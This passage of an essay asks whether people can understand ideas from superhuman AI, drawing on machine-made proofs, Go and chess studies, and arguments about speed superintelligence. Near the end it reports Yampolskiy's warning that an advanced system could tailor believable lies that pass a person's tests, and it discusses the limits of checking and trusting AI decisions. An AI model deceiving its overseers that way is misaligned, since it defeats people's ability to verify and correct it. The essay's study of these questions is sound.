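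The model took about 80 minutes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem*. Lichtman, Tao and six others then developed its output into a general method. Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*, present it in terms of chance:

1. Take a large number and divide it by one of its factors, chosen at random from those that are primes or powers of primes. Do the same to the result, and continue down to 1.
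2. The chance of dividing by a power of the prime *p* is log *p* divided by the logarithm of the current number. From 12, you divide by 2 with a probability of 28 per cent, by 4 with 28 per cent and by 3 with 44 per cent. These always add up to 100 per cent, because log 2 + log 2 + log 3 = log 12.
3. Every number in the resulting chain divides all the earlier ones, so the chain can contain at most one member of a primitive set. The chances of its landing on each member therefore add up to at most 1.
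4. If you choose the starting numbers in the right proportions, the chance of landing on a large number *a* is very close to 1/(*a* log *a*). So the weights can't add up to much more than 1.

Researchers had passed over this approach since Erdős's first paper on the subject in 1935. They usually began by translating such problems into probability. The model kept the problem in its original terms, but Tao told Nature that its solution still contained a hidden link between whole numbers and probability. He thought that making this link explicit would matter more than solving the one problem. Lichtman compared the proof to a chess opening that players had overlooked because of their taste.

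The mathematicians learned a great deal from it. With more help from the models, they used the method to give a short proof of a related conjecture that had taken Lichtman four years, and to settle a corrected version of another. Colleagues adapted it from whole numbers to polynomials and permutations. Alexeev and colleagues can also explain why it fails on another of Erdős's problems, which allows numbers that aren't whole and so lacks the exact pattern of divisibility that the chains rely on.

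They can explain the idea, apply it to new cases and foresee its limits, so by any reasonable standard they understand it. Egan would expect this. No one had found the idea in ninety years, but specialists understood it within weeks of seeing it. This was an easy test of Egan's view, though, because the proof was short and used a function every number theorist knows.

### Hundreds of proofs in a day

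On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and each published result took on average as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI considered 63 per cent of the 372 problems fully solved and a further 27 per cent solved in special cases. About 42 per cent came with a complete Lean proof, but four days after publication nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

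OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs might contain errors. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because one had a wrong sign and the other two depended on it, and it revised 14 more (Techno-Science, *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, 2026). These 17 are a small share of the 722, but the company's own checks found the problems within a day.

Even correct proofs were hard to read. One manuscript proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can do even slightly better than the known approximate ones on many optimisation problems. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quoted messages from his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for much of her career. She found the manuscript impossible to read without help from an AI. It cited earlier work without explaining why it applied,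 and it scattered connected claims over many pages. When she asked OpenAI's model Astra what one central construction was for, it pieced together a sensible answer.

Her other complaint was about the mathematics. The proof depends on a new kind of code, a way of spreading information over many symbols, and on the first evening she called it "some alien craziness". If people could never see the point of such a construction, Yudkowsky would have the example he needs. But she could already say how the code differed from familiar ones, suspected that a more natural code might also work, and thought there was "a lot for us to learn from the aliens".

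A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean code for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution doesn't correspond to the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI said its models might have produced two different proofs. So a mathematician who struggles with the paper can't assume that a computer has checked its argument.

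### A quarter of a million pages

Later proofs were longer still. On 10 November five physicists accepted OpenAI's proof that Yang–Mills theory, which describes three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. They had checked that about a million lines of Lean code addressed the right problem, but they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof (Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*). The proof builds on techniques that the mathematician Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, believed that with "ten Balabans" people would have finished the job by the 1990s. If he is right, people had not finished it because too few of them were working on it, rather than because they lacked a concept.

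Ten days later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 claim about how prime numbers are distributed. He had worked on it for about six weeks with the company's model Claude. At first he chose which directions to explore, but by the end, he said, Claude had far surpassed him. He released about 17 million lines of Lean code and no paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, 2026). The next day the Lean community certified that the code proves the hypothesis. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge himself does not yet understand all the arguments.

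A mathematician who read one page an hour for 2,000 hours a year would need 125 years to read the proof's 250,000 pages. A hundred mathematicians could share the work and finish in 15 months, but each would know only one per cent of the proof. Egan would regard this as a matter of patience. The situation is still new, because the mathematicians who classified the finite simple groups each understood the part they had written, whereas this proof may have parts that no human understands.

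The 17 million lines are a smaller obstacle to understanding the proof than they seem. In September Anthropic's agents translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, which took about 13 million lines, and specialists have understood that proof since the 1990s. Andrew Wiles's two papers on it, one of them with Richard Taylor, come to about 130 pages, but the code also has to include much of the literature they rely on. Some of the Riemann code presumably covers earlier literature too. The length of the written versions is a more serious obstacle, though nobody has yet tried very hard to shorten them.

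Tao, who had been enthusiastic about problem 1196, said of the Riemann proof, "We've learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did" (The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*). He spoke within days of the announcement, when nobody could have read more than a fraction of the proof. Aaronson expects that extracting the ideas will take years. Leo de Moura, who created Lean, thinks researchers can understand such a proof by splitting it into parts.

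### Too long, or missing an idea?

In interviews described by HeadTopics, all recorded before Alpöge's announcement, Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto said that people might fail to understand a proof because it is badly explained or because it is too complex for anyone to get through in a lifetime. Better writing would remove the first obstacle and more time would remove the second, so both are quantitative. The obstacle would be qualitative if people had time to read a well-explained proof and could check every line, but could never see the point of a concept it depended on.

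A proof certified by Lean can't contain a term that people are unable to define, because every definition in a Lean file unfolds, after enough steps, into a few basic notions that students can learn. But people can have a definition without seeing why anyone would want it. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London imagined pressing a button and getting a billion lines defining one function after another, with no explanation of what any of them is for.

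A proof can also be long because the reasoner lacks a concept. In 1987 the logician George Boolos described a simple inference that takes about a page to prove if you may talk about sets of numbers. The inference is still valid in a weaker logic that doesn't allow this, but every proof there has more symbols than the universe could hold. A reasoner confined to the weaker logic would think the problem was merely long. If a machine had a concept that no human could grasp, and translated its reasoning into concepts humans have, the result might look like Alpöge's 250,000 pages.

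It might look the same if the machine had no such concept and had simply worked through a great many steps. The Riemann proof is said to draw on much of the number theory of the last fifty years, which suggests a huge combination of known ideas. In that case Claude has no short explanation to give, and neither people nor machines have found one yet. To tell the two cases apart, mathematicians will have to see whether more readers, over more years, keep finding shorter arguments that students can use, or whether people come to understand every part of the proof but still can't predict where its method would work next, while a machine can.

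### A record of successes

Nothing in this history has been identified as a barrier to human understanding. Quantum mechanics became a university course, a hundred people together classified the finite simple groups, and the proofs that nobody yet understands are only weeks old. But this is weak evidence that no barrier exists. Until recently, a theory entered the textbooks only after somebody had thought of it and explained it to others, so any theory beyond human understanding would have been left out.

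Machine-written proofs that a computer has checked partly remove this bias. OpenAI's October release includes Lean proofs for about 156 of its 372 groups of results, and the proofs were listed whether or not anyone could follow them. Mathematicians can return to the list in five, ten and twenty years and count how many they can explain, and the ones they gave up on will still be there. A few unexplained proofs wouldn't show much, since the four-colour theorem still has no clear explanation after fifty years, and there may not be one.

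Even this list is a biased sample. OpenAI published the successes from about 4,000 problems, all of which people had thought of, and the model learned its mathematics from human writing. The ideas most likely to be out of reach are answers to questions no human has asked, and nobody has begun to collect those.

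## Teaching people what stronger machines know

In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion at the board game Go. One of its moves was so unusual that the program put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. Ke Jie, then the world's top player, lost 3–0 to a stronger version the next year. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* (Gobet and Sala, 2019) quotes him as saying that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go".

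Board games are a convenient way to test the threshold claim because programs play them far better than people do, and researchers can set as many new problems as they like and score the answers.

### What Go players learned

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analyses more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made in the first 60 moves of their games between 1950 and 2021. For each position, KataGo, a program much stronger than any person, found the best move and estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the move the player made. A move's score is 100 minus the difference in percentage points. If the best move gives a 55 per cent chance of winning and the player's move gives 52 per cent, the player's move scores 97.

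The scores hardly changed for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016. Players also began to leave known sequences of moves earlier in the game. Before the new programs, a move that left a known sequence was on average about 0.6 points worse than a familiar one. Afterwards it was only about 0.1 points worse, even though familiar moves had improved by 0.6 points. The programs probably caused the improvement. *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment in which Go players in the Korean army had no access to the programs and didn't improve significantly, while their peers with access did.

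The players might have memorised what the programs did. Brinkmann and colleagues (2022), in *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, point out that human moves have matched those of such programs much more often since 2017, and suggest that people are copying them. Shin and colleagues looked for improvements that copying couldn't explain. When they left out the roughly 40 per cent of moves that KataGo would also have chosen, the rest still showed a similar improvement. Moves 21 to 50 got better too, although by move 21 about 99 per cent of games had departed from every sequence on record. Players also replied better to an opponent who had just departed from the program's choice, when a memorised sequence would no longer help. The rise in novelty hardly changed when Shin and colleagues added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the historical record, which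 made a move copied from a program less likely to count as new.

This is good evidence that players learned something they could use in new positions, but weaker evidence that they understood it. Much Go knowledge concerns patterns in one corner of the board, and a player can copy such a pattern into a game where the overall position is new. For example, professionals now often invade a corner very early, which earlier teachers considered a mistake. A player can do this successfully just by copying the programs. To find out whether she understands the invasion, we would have to ask her why it works and when it wouldn't.

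The improvement also levelled off. According to *Computers and chess masters*, the quality of moves settled about two percentage points above its old level within two years of a free program's release in 2017. Younger players gained considerably more than older ones. But *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* gives the highest rating any human has reached as 3,900 and the rating of AlphaGo Zero, a program from 2017, as 5,185. By the standard formula, a player rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 against AlphaGo Zero.

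Yudkowsky could argue that these learners stopped improving well short of the machine. But the programs only showed players good moves and the chances of winning, without explaining why the moves were good, so the players may have reached the limit of what people can learn from examples. They also played against a clock, and Egan's claim doesn't cover tasks done in real time.

### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero

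A more direct test is to find one thing that a machine knows and people don't, and try to teach it. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, did this with a DeepMind program that became superhuman at chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero has a neural network that turns each position into thousands of numbers, and uses them to estimate who is winning and which moves look promising. It then searches through the lines of play that could follow. The researchers extracted concepts from it in three steps:

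1. They took positions in which the search had found one line of play clearly better than another. They chose positions where two versions of AlphaZero of different strength disagreed about the best move, so that they would find concepts it had learned late in its training.
2. They looked for a set of weights, most of them zero, that gave the network's numbers a higher weighted total at each step of the better line than at the same step of the worse one. They treated this set of weights as a concept.
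3. They searched for other positions in which the same weights separated the better line from the worse one. These became puzzles illustrating the concept.

Suppose a layer of the network had only three numbers, with values of 2, 5 and 1 for the better line and 2, 3 and 4 for the worse one. A weight of 1 on the second number and 0 on the others would separate the lines. The real layers had 16,384 numbers each.

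Many of the concepts that came out of this were already familiar to chess players or fitted only one position, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters. The first kept only concepts that could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero, one that agreed with the finished program on fewer than a fifth of a concept's puzzles. The earlier version trained on some of the puzzles and was tested on the others. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts. The second tested for novelty, keeping a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's own games could reproduce it more accurately than patterns from human games. It removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts, leaving 17 or 18 of every original 1,000.

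The human students were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each tried to solve puzzles on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
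| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

(The paper gives the fourth player's gain as 6 percentage points, which would fit 7 out of 16.)

In one puzzle, a grandmaster put a bishop on a natural square. AlphaZero first moves the bishop further up the board, which tempts Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then brings it back to the square the grandmaster chose. The pawn's advance exposes Black's king, so White can later give up the queen, the strongest piece, for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice would lose. Chess players have long known how to provoke weaknesses and sacrifice queens, but this combination was new to the grandmaster. The grandmaster called another of the concept's plans useful but "not natural". After studying the concept,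 the grandmaster's score rose from 0 out of 4 to 2 out of 4.

The grandmasters could apply some of what they had learned to positions they had never seen, though they might not have been able to explain it. Schut and colleagues can describe this concept only roughly, and they concede that it isn't obvious what its puzzles have in common.

The study was also very small. Of the 13 concepts, the players did better on eight, the same on three and worse on two. If the lessons had made no difference and scores were equally likely to rise or fall, at least eight of the ten changes would still be improvements about once in 18 attempts. The average gain was statistically significant by the researchers' calculation, but they call the result only a proof of concept. They also acknowledge that the lessons may have taught the players to look for strange moves in general. They ruled out a similar explanation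 for the machine student by having it study random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped it much less, but they ran no such comparison for the grandmasters.

The grandmasters saw only concepts that had passed the teachability filter, meaning that a student had already learned them from examples, so we can't tell what share of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. But the student was a weaker version of AlphaZero, so the filter didn't favour ideas that suit human minds. The grandmasters were world champions, yet they didn't improve on five of the concepts this student had learned from puzzles. With only about four puzzles before the teaching and four after, that could easily be bad luck. If the difference lasted through years of teaching, it would be the kind of evidence Yudkowsky needs.

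### Designs for a better detector

Physicists have tried to understand machine-made designs for experiments. Gravitational waves are tiny ripples in space from events such as collisions between black holes. To detect them, the LIGO observatory uses a partly reflecting mirror, called a beamsplitter, to divide laser light between two four-kilometre arms at right angles. A passing wave stretches one arm and shrinks the other, which changes how the beams combine when they return.

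Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023), in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, used a computer to search for better detector layouts. Their template was a grid of beamsplitters surrounded by mirrors. A mirror that lets all the light through has no effect, so a program can turn the template into very different detectors by adjusting its settings. A three-by-three grid has up to 187 of them. The program kept changes that made the simulated detector more sensitive and removed parts that had no effect. After about 1.5 million hours of processor time, it had found 50 designs that beat Voyager, a planned successor to today's LIGO detectors, even when the researchers had tuned Voyager for the same purpose. The best design for studying the aftermath of neutron-star mergers was on average 4.1 times as sensitive. It could detect mergers 4.1 times as far away, which means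 covering about 69 times as much space, so it should observe about 69 times as many.

The physicists then analyzed how several of the best designs worked. Most of these had a separate laser for each arm and a beamsplitter at the corner where the arms meet. This arrangement has two outputs instead of one. If the lasers are exactly out of step, the ordinary laser light reaches the two outputs with opposite signs, while the signal from a gravitational wave has the same sign at both. A mirror that closes one output makes everything combine at the other, where the laser light cancels and the signal adds. Some designs leave both outputs open and use the laser light to amplify the signal.

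The physicists can explain why this layout works and what would happen if somebody changed it, so they understand it. They have explained several of the 50 designs and published the whole collection for others to study. An unexplained design may only need someone to spend time on it.

This success supports Deutsch's view of people as explainers. But the program contained no explanation for people to learn, because it only adjusted numbers and kept whatever worked in the simulation. The physicists came up with the explanation themselves, so the case doesn't test whether people can learn another mind's concepts.

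### Do machines have concepts that people can't learn?

Alien concepts are concepts that a machine uses but people could never learn. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi conjecture that few or no alien concepts are vital to the behaviour of general intelligences based on neural networks. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks work inside, depends on some version of this "no alien concepts" conjecture being true, since nobody could explain a network whose main concepts were incomprehensible. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that they give no arguments for the conjecture.

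They restate it as the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its strong form is that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of any intelligence within "some explanatory complexity class". They compare this to Turing's universality but leave it to others to define the class, and the principle's meaning depends on that definition. The principle is true by definition if the class includes only minds whose explanations people can follow, and it is nearly the same as Egan's claim if the class includes every mind that can explain anything. The weak form, that people can understand most of the important behaviour, may not help Egan much, because an explanation could account for 95 per cent of what AlphaZero does and leave out the 5 per cent that makes it better than grandmasters.

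There is some evidence that people and machines arrive at the same concepts. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues (2022) recovered many human chess concepts from the activations inside AlphaZero's neural network, although it had never seen a human game. One reader of the paper on the forum LessWrong thought it would be shocking if nobody could translate the network into human terms, because people invented chess and have studied it for centuries. A network trained on proteins or the weather might share fewer concepts with us.

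AlphaZero's games also probably contain something that human games lack. Schut and colleagues counted the independent patterns that each set of games produced in one layer of the network, and found 8,269 for AlphaZero and 7,857 for grandmasters, or about 5 per cent more for AlphaZero. This doesn't show that people couldn't learn what their games lack. The researchers suspect that the difference lies partly in habits. For example, AlphaZero gives less weight to how many pieces it has and switches more readily from one side of the board to the other.

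Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) that the words people already have are not enough to understand AI. The AlphaZero study, which Been Kim also worked on, gives one reason to think so. Describing a new concept in ordinary language makes it sound like a familiar one, so a truly new concept may need a new word.

Egan can accept this, because people often invent words for new ideas. Physicists had no word for entropy until 1865, and students now learn what it means. His view only requires that people could learn to recognise whatever the new words stand for.

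A machine can also be good at something without having a concept to teach. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) examines a network that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. The network falls to near amateur level in Chess960, which shuffles the pieces' starting positions, so much of its skill seems to consist of patterns tied to familiar positions. If people couldn't acquire that skill, it might be because they can't memorise so many patterns, which is a difference in scale.

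### An experiment to tell slow learners from stuck ones

The grandmasters' results suggest that people can learn some of what a superhuman machine knows. If the grandmasters had learned nothing, it wouldn't have followed that they never could. They had limited time and no explanations in words, and they couldn't try out their own moves to see how AlphaZero would answer. A better experiment would go as follows:

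1. Researchers remove concepts from a superhuman network one at a time to find out which ones make it play better. They choose some of these at random, including any that look impossible to teach, and publish the list so that nobody can drop the failures later.
2. They test the lessons on weaker machines. If a machine can learn a concept from them, they contain enough information.
3. They teach the concepts to experts for many years. The experts have notebooks, colleagues and the freedom to question the network, and get a new teaching method whenever they stop improving. A comparison group studies the network's play in random positions.
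4. The experts take tests on new positions, with paper and no time limit but without the network. They also explain each concept to a colleague, who takes the same test, and predict how the network's moves would change without it.

Even then, it would take a long time to tell a slow learner from one who is stuck. Suppose the network scores 95 on the test and an expert scores 40, 50 and 55 in her first three years. If each gain is half the one before, she will never get past 60. If her gains are instead 10, then a half of 10, a third of 10, a quarter of 10 and so on, her score will keep rising without limit. In the fourth year, she would score 57.5 in the first case and 58.3 in the second, which no test could reliably tell apart. By the tenth year, the scores would be about 60 and 68. In the second case she could in principle match the network, but it would take almost 140 years, which is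 longer than she will live.

Yudkowsky's case would be strong if weaker machines learned a concept from the same lessons as human experts, but the experts levelled off at about the same score however they were taught. It would be weaker if bigger diagrams or better notes raised the experts' score, because the obstacle would then be storage.

Researchers could run a similar experiment much sooner with machines as the only students. A large network would teach a small one that had unlimited time and an external memory, and people who understood the lesson could see what the student was missing. A small network that got stuck might just be below Egan's threshold. But if researchers tried a range of sizes, and each network got further than the next smaller one before it got stuck for good, they would have reason to doubt that there is a threshold.

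## What the answer implies for people and superintelligent systems

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes three ways a system could far exceed people. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together achieve far more than any existing organisation. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and much cleverer, in roughly the way that people are cleverer than chimpanzees.

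The threshold claim is compatible with Bostrom's speed and collective forms of superintelligence, and it rules out only part of what he means by quality superintelligence. If the claim is true, no system can have an idea that people could never understand, but a system could still come up with good ideas far more often than people do and make fewer mistakes.

### A year of thought at 10,000 times human speed

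In *The Singularity Is Far*, Aaronson imagines a mind that thinks 10,000 times faster than a person. A person would need 10,000 years to retrace one year of its thought, which is nearly as long as people have been farming. To this mind, a cup falling off a table would seem to take more than an hour to reach the floor.

Learning an idea is much quicker than discovering it, because people rarely need to retrace all the thinking behind it. Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for seven years, but a specialist can study his proof in months. Suppose people can learn the fast mind's ideas in a thousandth of the time they would need to discover them. One person could then learn in ten years what the mind worked out in one year, and ten people could keep up with it by dividing the subject between them.

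Copies of the mind would be harder to keep up with. Ten thousand of them would do 100 million years' worth of human thinking every year, and 100,000 people would have to study full-time to learn the results. A million copies would require ten million students, which is more than all the world's researchers in 2018 (just under nine million, according to UNESCO).

Such numbers are plausible. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, estimate that effective computing power has been growing about tenfold a year through better chips, more spending and more efficient programs. If that continued for ten years, computers could run about ten billion copies of an AI system for every copy they can run today, which is more copies than there are people. The researchers stress that the estimate is very uncertain.

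They also set a high bar for superintelligence. It should reliably beat tens of thousands of experts working together on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and take at most about a tenth of the time. But they find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running far faster than today's systems, would count as superintelligent, even if none were cleverer than a person.

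### Winning without deeper ideas

*What To Do*, a 2011 forum discussion about a blog post by the mathematician John Baez, includes a reply to Egan that accepts his view of minds for the sake of argument:

1. Suppose that no mind can be qualitatively superior to a human one.
2. AI systems could still be millions of times faster than people, multiply by copying themselves, coordinate better, and match the best performer in every field.
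3. Science has given some human societies a decisive advantage over others, and growth rates changed enormously in the Industrial Revolution, although people had the same brains as before.
4. So even someone who is certain that Egan is right can't rule out an explosion in what AI systems can do.

The Battle of Omdurman in 1898 supports the third step. A British-led army with machine guns and modern artillery killed about 12,000 Sudanese soldiers and lost fewer than 50 of its own. The Sudanese were capable of understanding a machine gun, but this didn't help them in the battle. The problem also appears in Egan's own fiction. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that some of his stories include civilisations that others can't reach only because they run at a different speed.

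The argument is sound, but it shows only that a decisive advantage is possible. Faster thinking doesn't speed up everything else. Genewein and colleagues list several limits on any intelligence. Signals can't travel faster than light, and computation takes energy. Nobody can measure the world with perfect precision, and some problems are too hard to solve exactly or have no general method of solution. Building things takes time, and so do experiments on living things and societies unless a computer can simulate them accurately. A clinical trial that follows patients for a year would still take a year, which would feel like 10,000 years to the fast mind. While it waited, people could study what it had done so far.

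We can't tell from these limits whether a particular feat, such as curing ageing, is possible. Genewein and colleagues still think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if we count groups of systems as well as single ones.

Groups of copies may achieve less than one would expect from their size. Human groups do well partly because their members work in parallel and partly because they know different things. If a thousand copies of one mathematician all overlook the same idea, the extra copies don't help them find it. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how much identical systems can gain from working together.

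How suddenly the gap opens also matters. AI systems that help to build better AI systems could speed up their own progress. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) concludes that growth that would in theory become infinite by a certain date is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. But growth could still be faster than exponential, and its pace would depend heavily on how long each round of improvement took. People would have some time to learn what had changed if each round took a year, but not if it took a day.

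### Explanation, tools and enhancement

Shared understanding would still help people take part in the machines' work. People who can follow a machine's reasons can object to its plans, propose others and adapt its ideas to their own purposes, as Lichtman and Tao did with the proof about primitive sets. They may also be able to correct the machine's mistakes. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that AI systems will probably combine superhuman abilities with errors that few people would make, sometimes within a single subject. If so, a person needn't be cleverer than a machine overall to notice when it is wrong.

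Genewein and colleagues consider a stricter definition of superintelligence, under which a system performs as well alone as with a large group of people helping it. They argue that even such a system would need people to direct it towards results that people find worthwhile. But people can do this only if they control the system, and understanding its ideas doesn't guarantee control.

To explain what they know, machines must also be able to put their ideas in a form people can use. Genewein and colleagues describe computer scientist Neil Lawrence's argument that people form simple, general ideas because they think much faster than they can communicate. A machine that exchanges data very quickly has less need to simplify, so it may form quite different ideas, or none as simple. This could make it a poor teacher even if people could understand everything it knew. Machines that learn from human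 writing seem to pick up many human ideas, but it is unclear whether this solves the problem.

Tools could make up for some of people's disadvantages. In the 2011 discussion, one participant complained that Egan was relying on an irrelevant hypothetical in which people can always get whatever unconscious software they need to match the AI systems of the day, and use it well. The complaint is fair, because the threshold claim is about what people could understand, not about who owns the computers or gets to use them first.

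Deutsch assumes that people can add to their brains any hardware that machines have, but the brain would limit how much the extra hardware could help. Suppose an implant does nine tenths of a woman's thinking instantly, and her brain does the remaining tenth at its usual speed. She now thinks ten times faster, and no improvement to the implant will make her faster unless it takes over more of her thinking. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. To match Aaronson's fast mind, her brain could do only a ten-thousandth of her thinking, which raises the question of how much of the resulting understanding would be hers.

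People could avoid this limit if someone could scan a whole brain and run it as a program. They could then speed themselves up and make copies of themselves, as machines can. Nobody can do this today, though Deutsch's argument requires only that it be possible. Machines might have those advantages for decades before people did, and the threshold claim gives no reason to think that people would ever catch up.

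In a trivial sense, people can also match a superintelligence at anything by building one and giving it the task. Genewein and colleagues exclude this from their comparison because it would make people superintelligent by definition.

### Is there much room above people?

François Chollet, the AI researcher who designed the ARC puzzles to test how well machines reason, thinks intelligence has an upper limit. In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Towell quotes a post in which Chollet compares increasing intelligence to "making the ball rounder" rather than making a tower taller. At some point the ball is so round that further improvement hardly matters. Towell takes him to mean that people are already close to that point.

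Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a mind turns experience into general ideas that it can use in new situations. He doesn't include speed or memory, which he thinks people can mostly get from external tools. Suppose the best possible learner needs four examples to master a kind of puzzle, and a person needs five. No machine can then beat her by more than one example. But a machine that gets through 10,000 kinds of puzzle while she studies one will soon know far more than she does. So even if Chollet is right about intelligence, people could still fall too far behind to catch up.

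Efficient learning has a limit in theory, since Solomonoff's method makes the fewest mistakes on average, although no program can carry it out. It is much less clear that people are close to that limit. Towell mentions in Chollet's favour that people score about 85 per cent on ARC and that AI systems did much worse. In December 2024, however, OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5 per cent on the original version of the test, using a very large amount of computing. This doesn't refute Chollet, because o3 had learned from far more data than any person sees. But people no longer have a lead on that test as evidence that they are near the limit.

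Towell thinks Chollet is wrong. He cites the No Free Lunch theorem, which implies that no learner is best at every possible problem, and infers that people are close to the limit only for the kinds of problem their ancestors faced. The theorem is weak support for this because it gives every possible problem equal weight, and nearly all of them have no pattern to learn, like most of the tasks in LeCun's count.

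Towell's other objection resembles Striepe's. You can write 500 variables in a notebook, but if you can relate only about seven at a time, you will miss any pattern that appears only when all 500 are considered together. His example is protein folding, which people failed to solve for decades, even with supercomputers, until AlphaFold predicted the shapes. But people built AlphaFold, so Chollet could count it as one of their external tools. AlphaFold predicts shapes without explaining them, but this doesn't show that there is an explanation people couldn't follow.

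### If some ideas are out of reach

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2019) argues that people will never understand some of a superintelligence's decisions. A completely accurate explanation has to include everything that contributed to the decision. If a system weighs billions of factors, such an explanation is little more than a copy of the system, and nobody could take it in. People can follow an explanation that leaves out most of the factors, but it is not accurate.

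One of his examples is a program that approves or refuses mortgages based on a hundred facts about each applicant. Suppose approval requires 50 points. A woman gets 30 for her income, 15 for her savings and 8 for the other 98 facts combined, so the program approves her with 53. If the bank tells her that her income and savings were the reason, it has named the two most important facts, but those two add up to only 45 points, which would have led to a refusal.

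This standard is too strict. Physicists explain that the pressure in a tyre rises on a hot day because the air molecules hit the walls harder and more often. Listing the path of every molecule wouldn't help anyone understand the rise. Yampolskiy also cites a theorem that no method can shorten every string of digits without losing information. This is correct, but strings with a pattern can often be shortened a great deal, and he doesn't show that a superintelligence's decisions would have no pattern. He accepts that another AI system would have the same trouble with a full explanation, so this part of his argument doesn't distinguish people from machines.

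He then argues that people would fail to understand some things even if a superintelligence explained them. He predicts a barrier at any concept that takes an IQ above 250 to grasp, because nobody has ever scored that high. But IQ scores only compare people with one another. With an average of 100 and the usual spread, about one person in 10²³ would score 250, so we would expect nobody to reach it even without a barrier. He also says that the gap between a superintelligence and an adult may be larger than the one between an adult and a small child. He is right if the two gaps are of the same kind, but Egan denies that they are.

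Yampolskiy's conclusion may still be right. If it is, people could check a superintelligence's results, ask for simplified explanations or trust it.

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it, and it works well when someone can say exactly what a correct answer would be. Towell accepts that it works for AlphaFold's predictions, because researchers can crystallise a protein and look at its shape. It works less well for a plan to reorganise an economy, which might take thirty years to succeed or fail. People could use one machine to check another, but Towell argues that such a chain has to end in something a person understands, or people are only trusting the machines. In mathematics it can end in the small kernel that checks Lean proofs, which programmers can read, but nobody has anything comparable for judging whether a plan would be good for people.

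Simplified accounts can be useful too. Yampolskiy gives the example of parents telling children where babies come from. They might say that a seed from the father joins an egg from the mother, or that a stork brings the baby. A child who hears the first answer can work out that a baby might look like both parents, but can't work that out from the stork story. So people could test a simplified account by checking whether its predictions come true. This wouldn't protect them from a machine that set out to deceive them. As Yampolskiy warns, an advanced system could tailor believable lies to a person's limits, and it could make those lies pass every test the person was likely to try.

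That leaves trust, on which people already depend for most things. A patient could study oncology for ten years, but she normally takes her doctor's word for it. If the threshold claim is true, people could rely on superintelligent systems in a similar way, because anyone who doubted a decision could study it. They wouldn't have to study very many. Suppose one decision in a hundred is harmful, but only someone who understands it can tell. If people chose 300 decisions at random and studied each until they understood it, they would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one harmful decision. (They would probably miss a single catastrophic decision among millions.)

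If the threshold claim is false, all the harmful decisions might be among those that nobody can understand, in which case studying more decisions wouldn't help. People could forbid the systems to act on any decision they couldn't explain. Yampolskiy thinks we should discourage this, because the systems would no longer make the best decisions they could. People might well accept worse decisions, but a country with such a rule could lose out to a rival without one.

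### Moral standing

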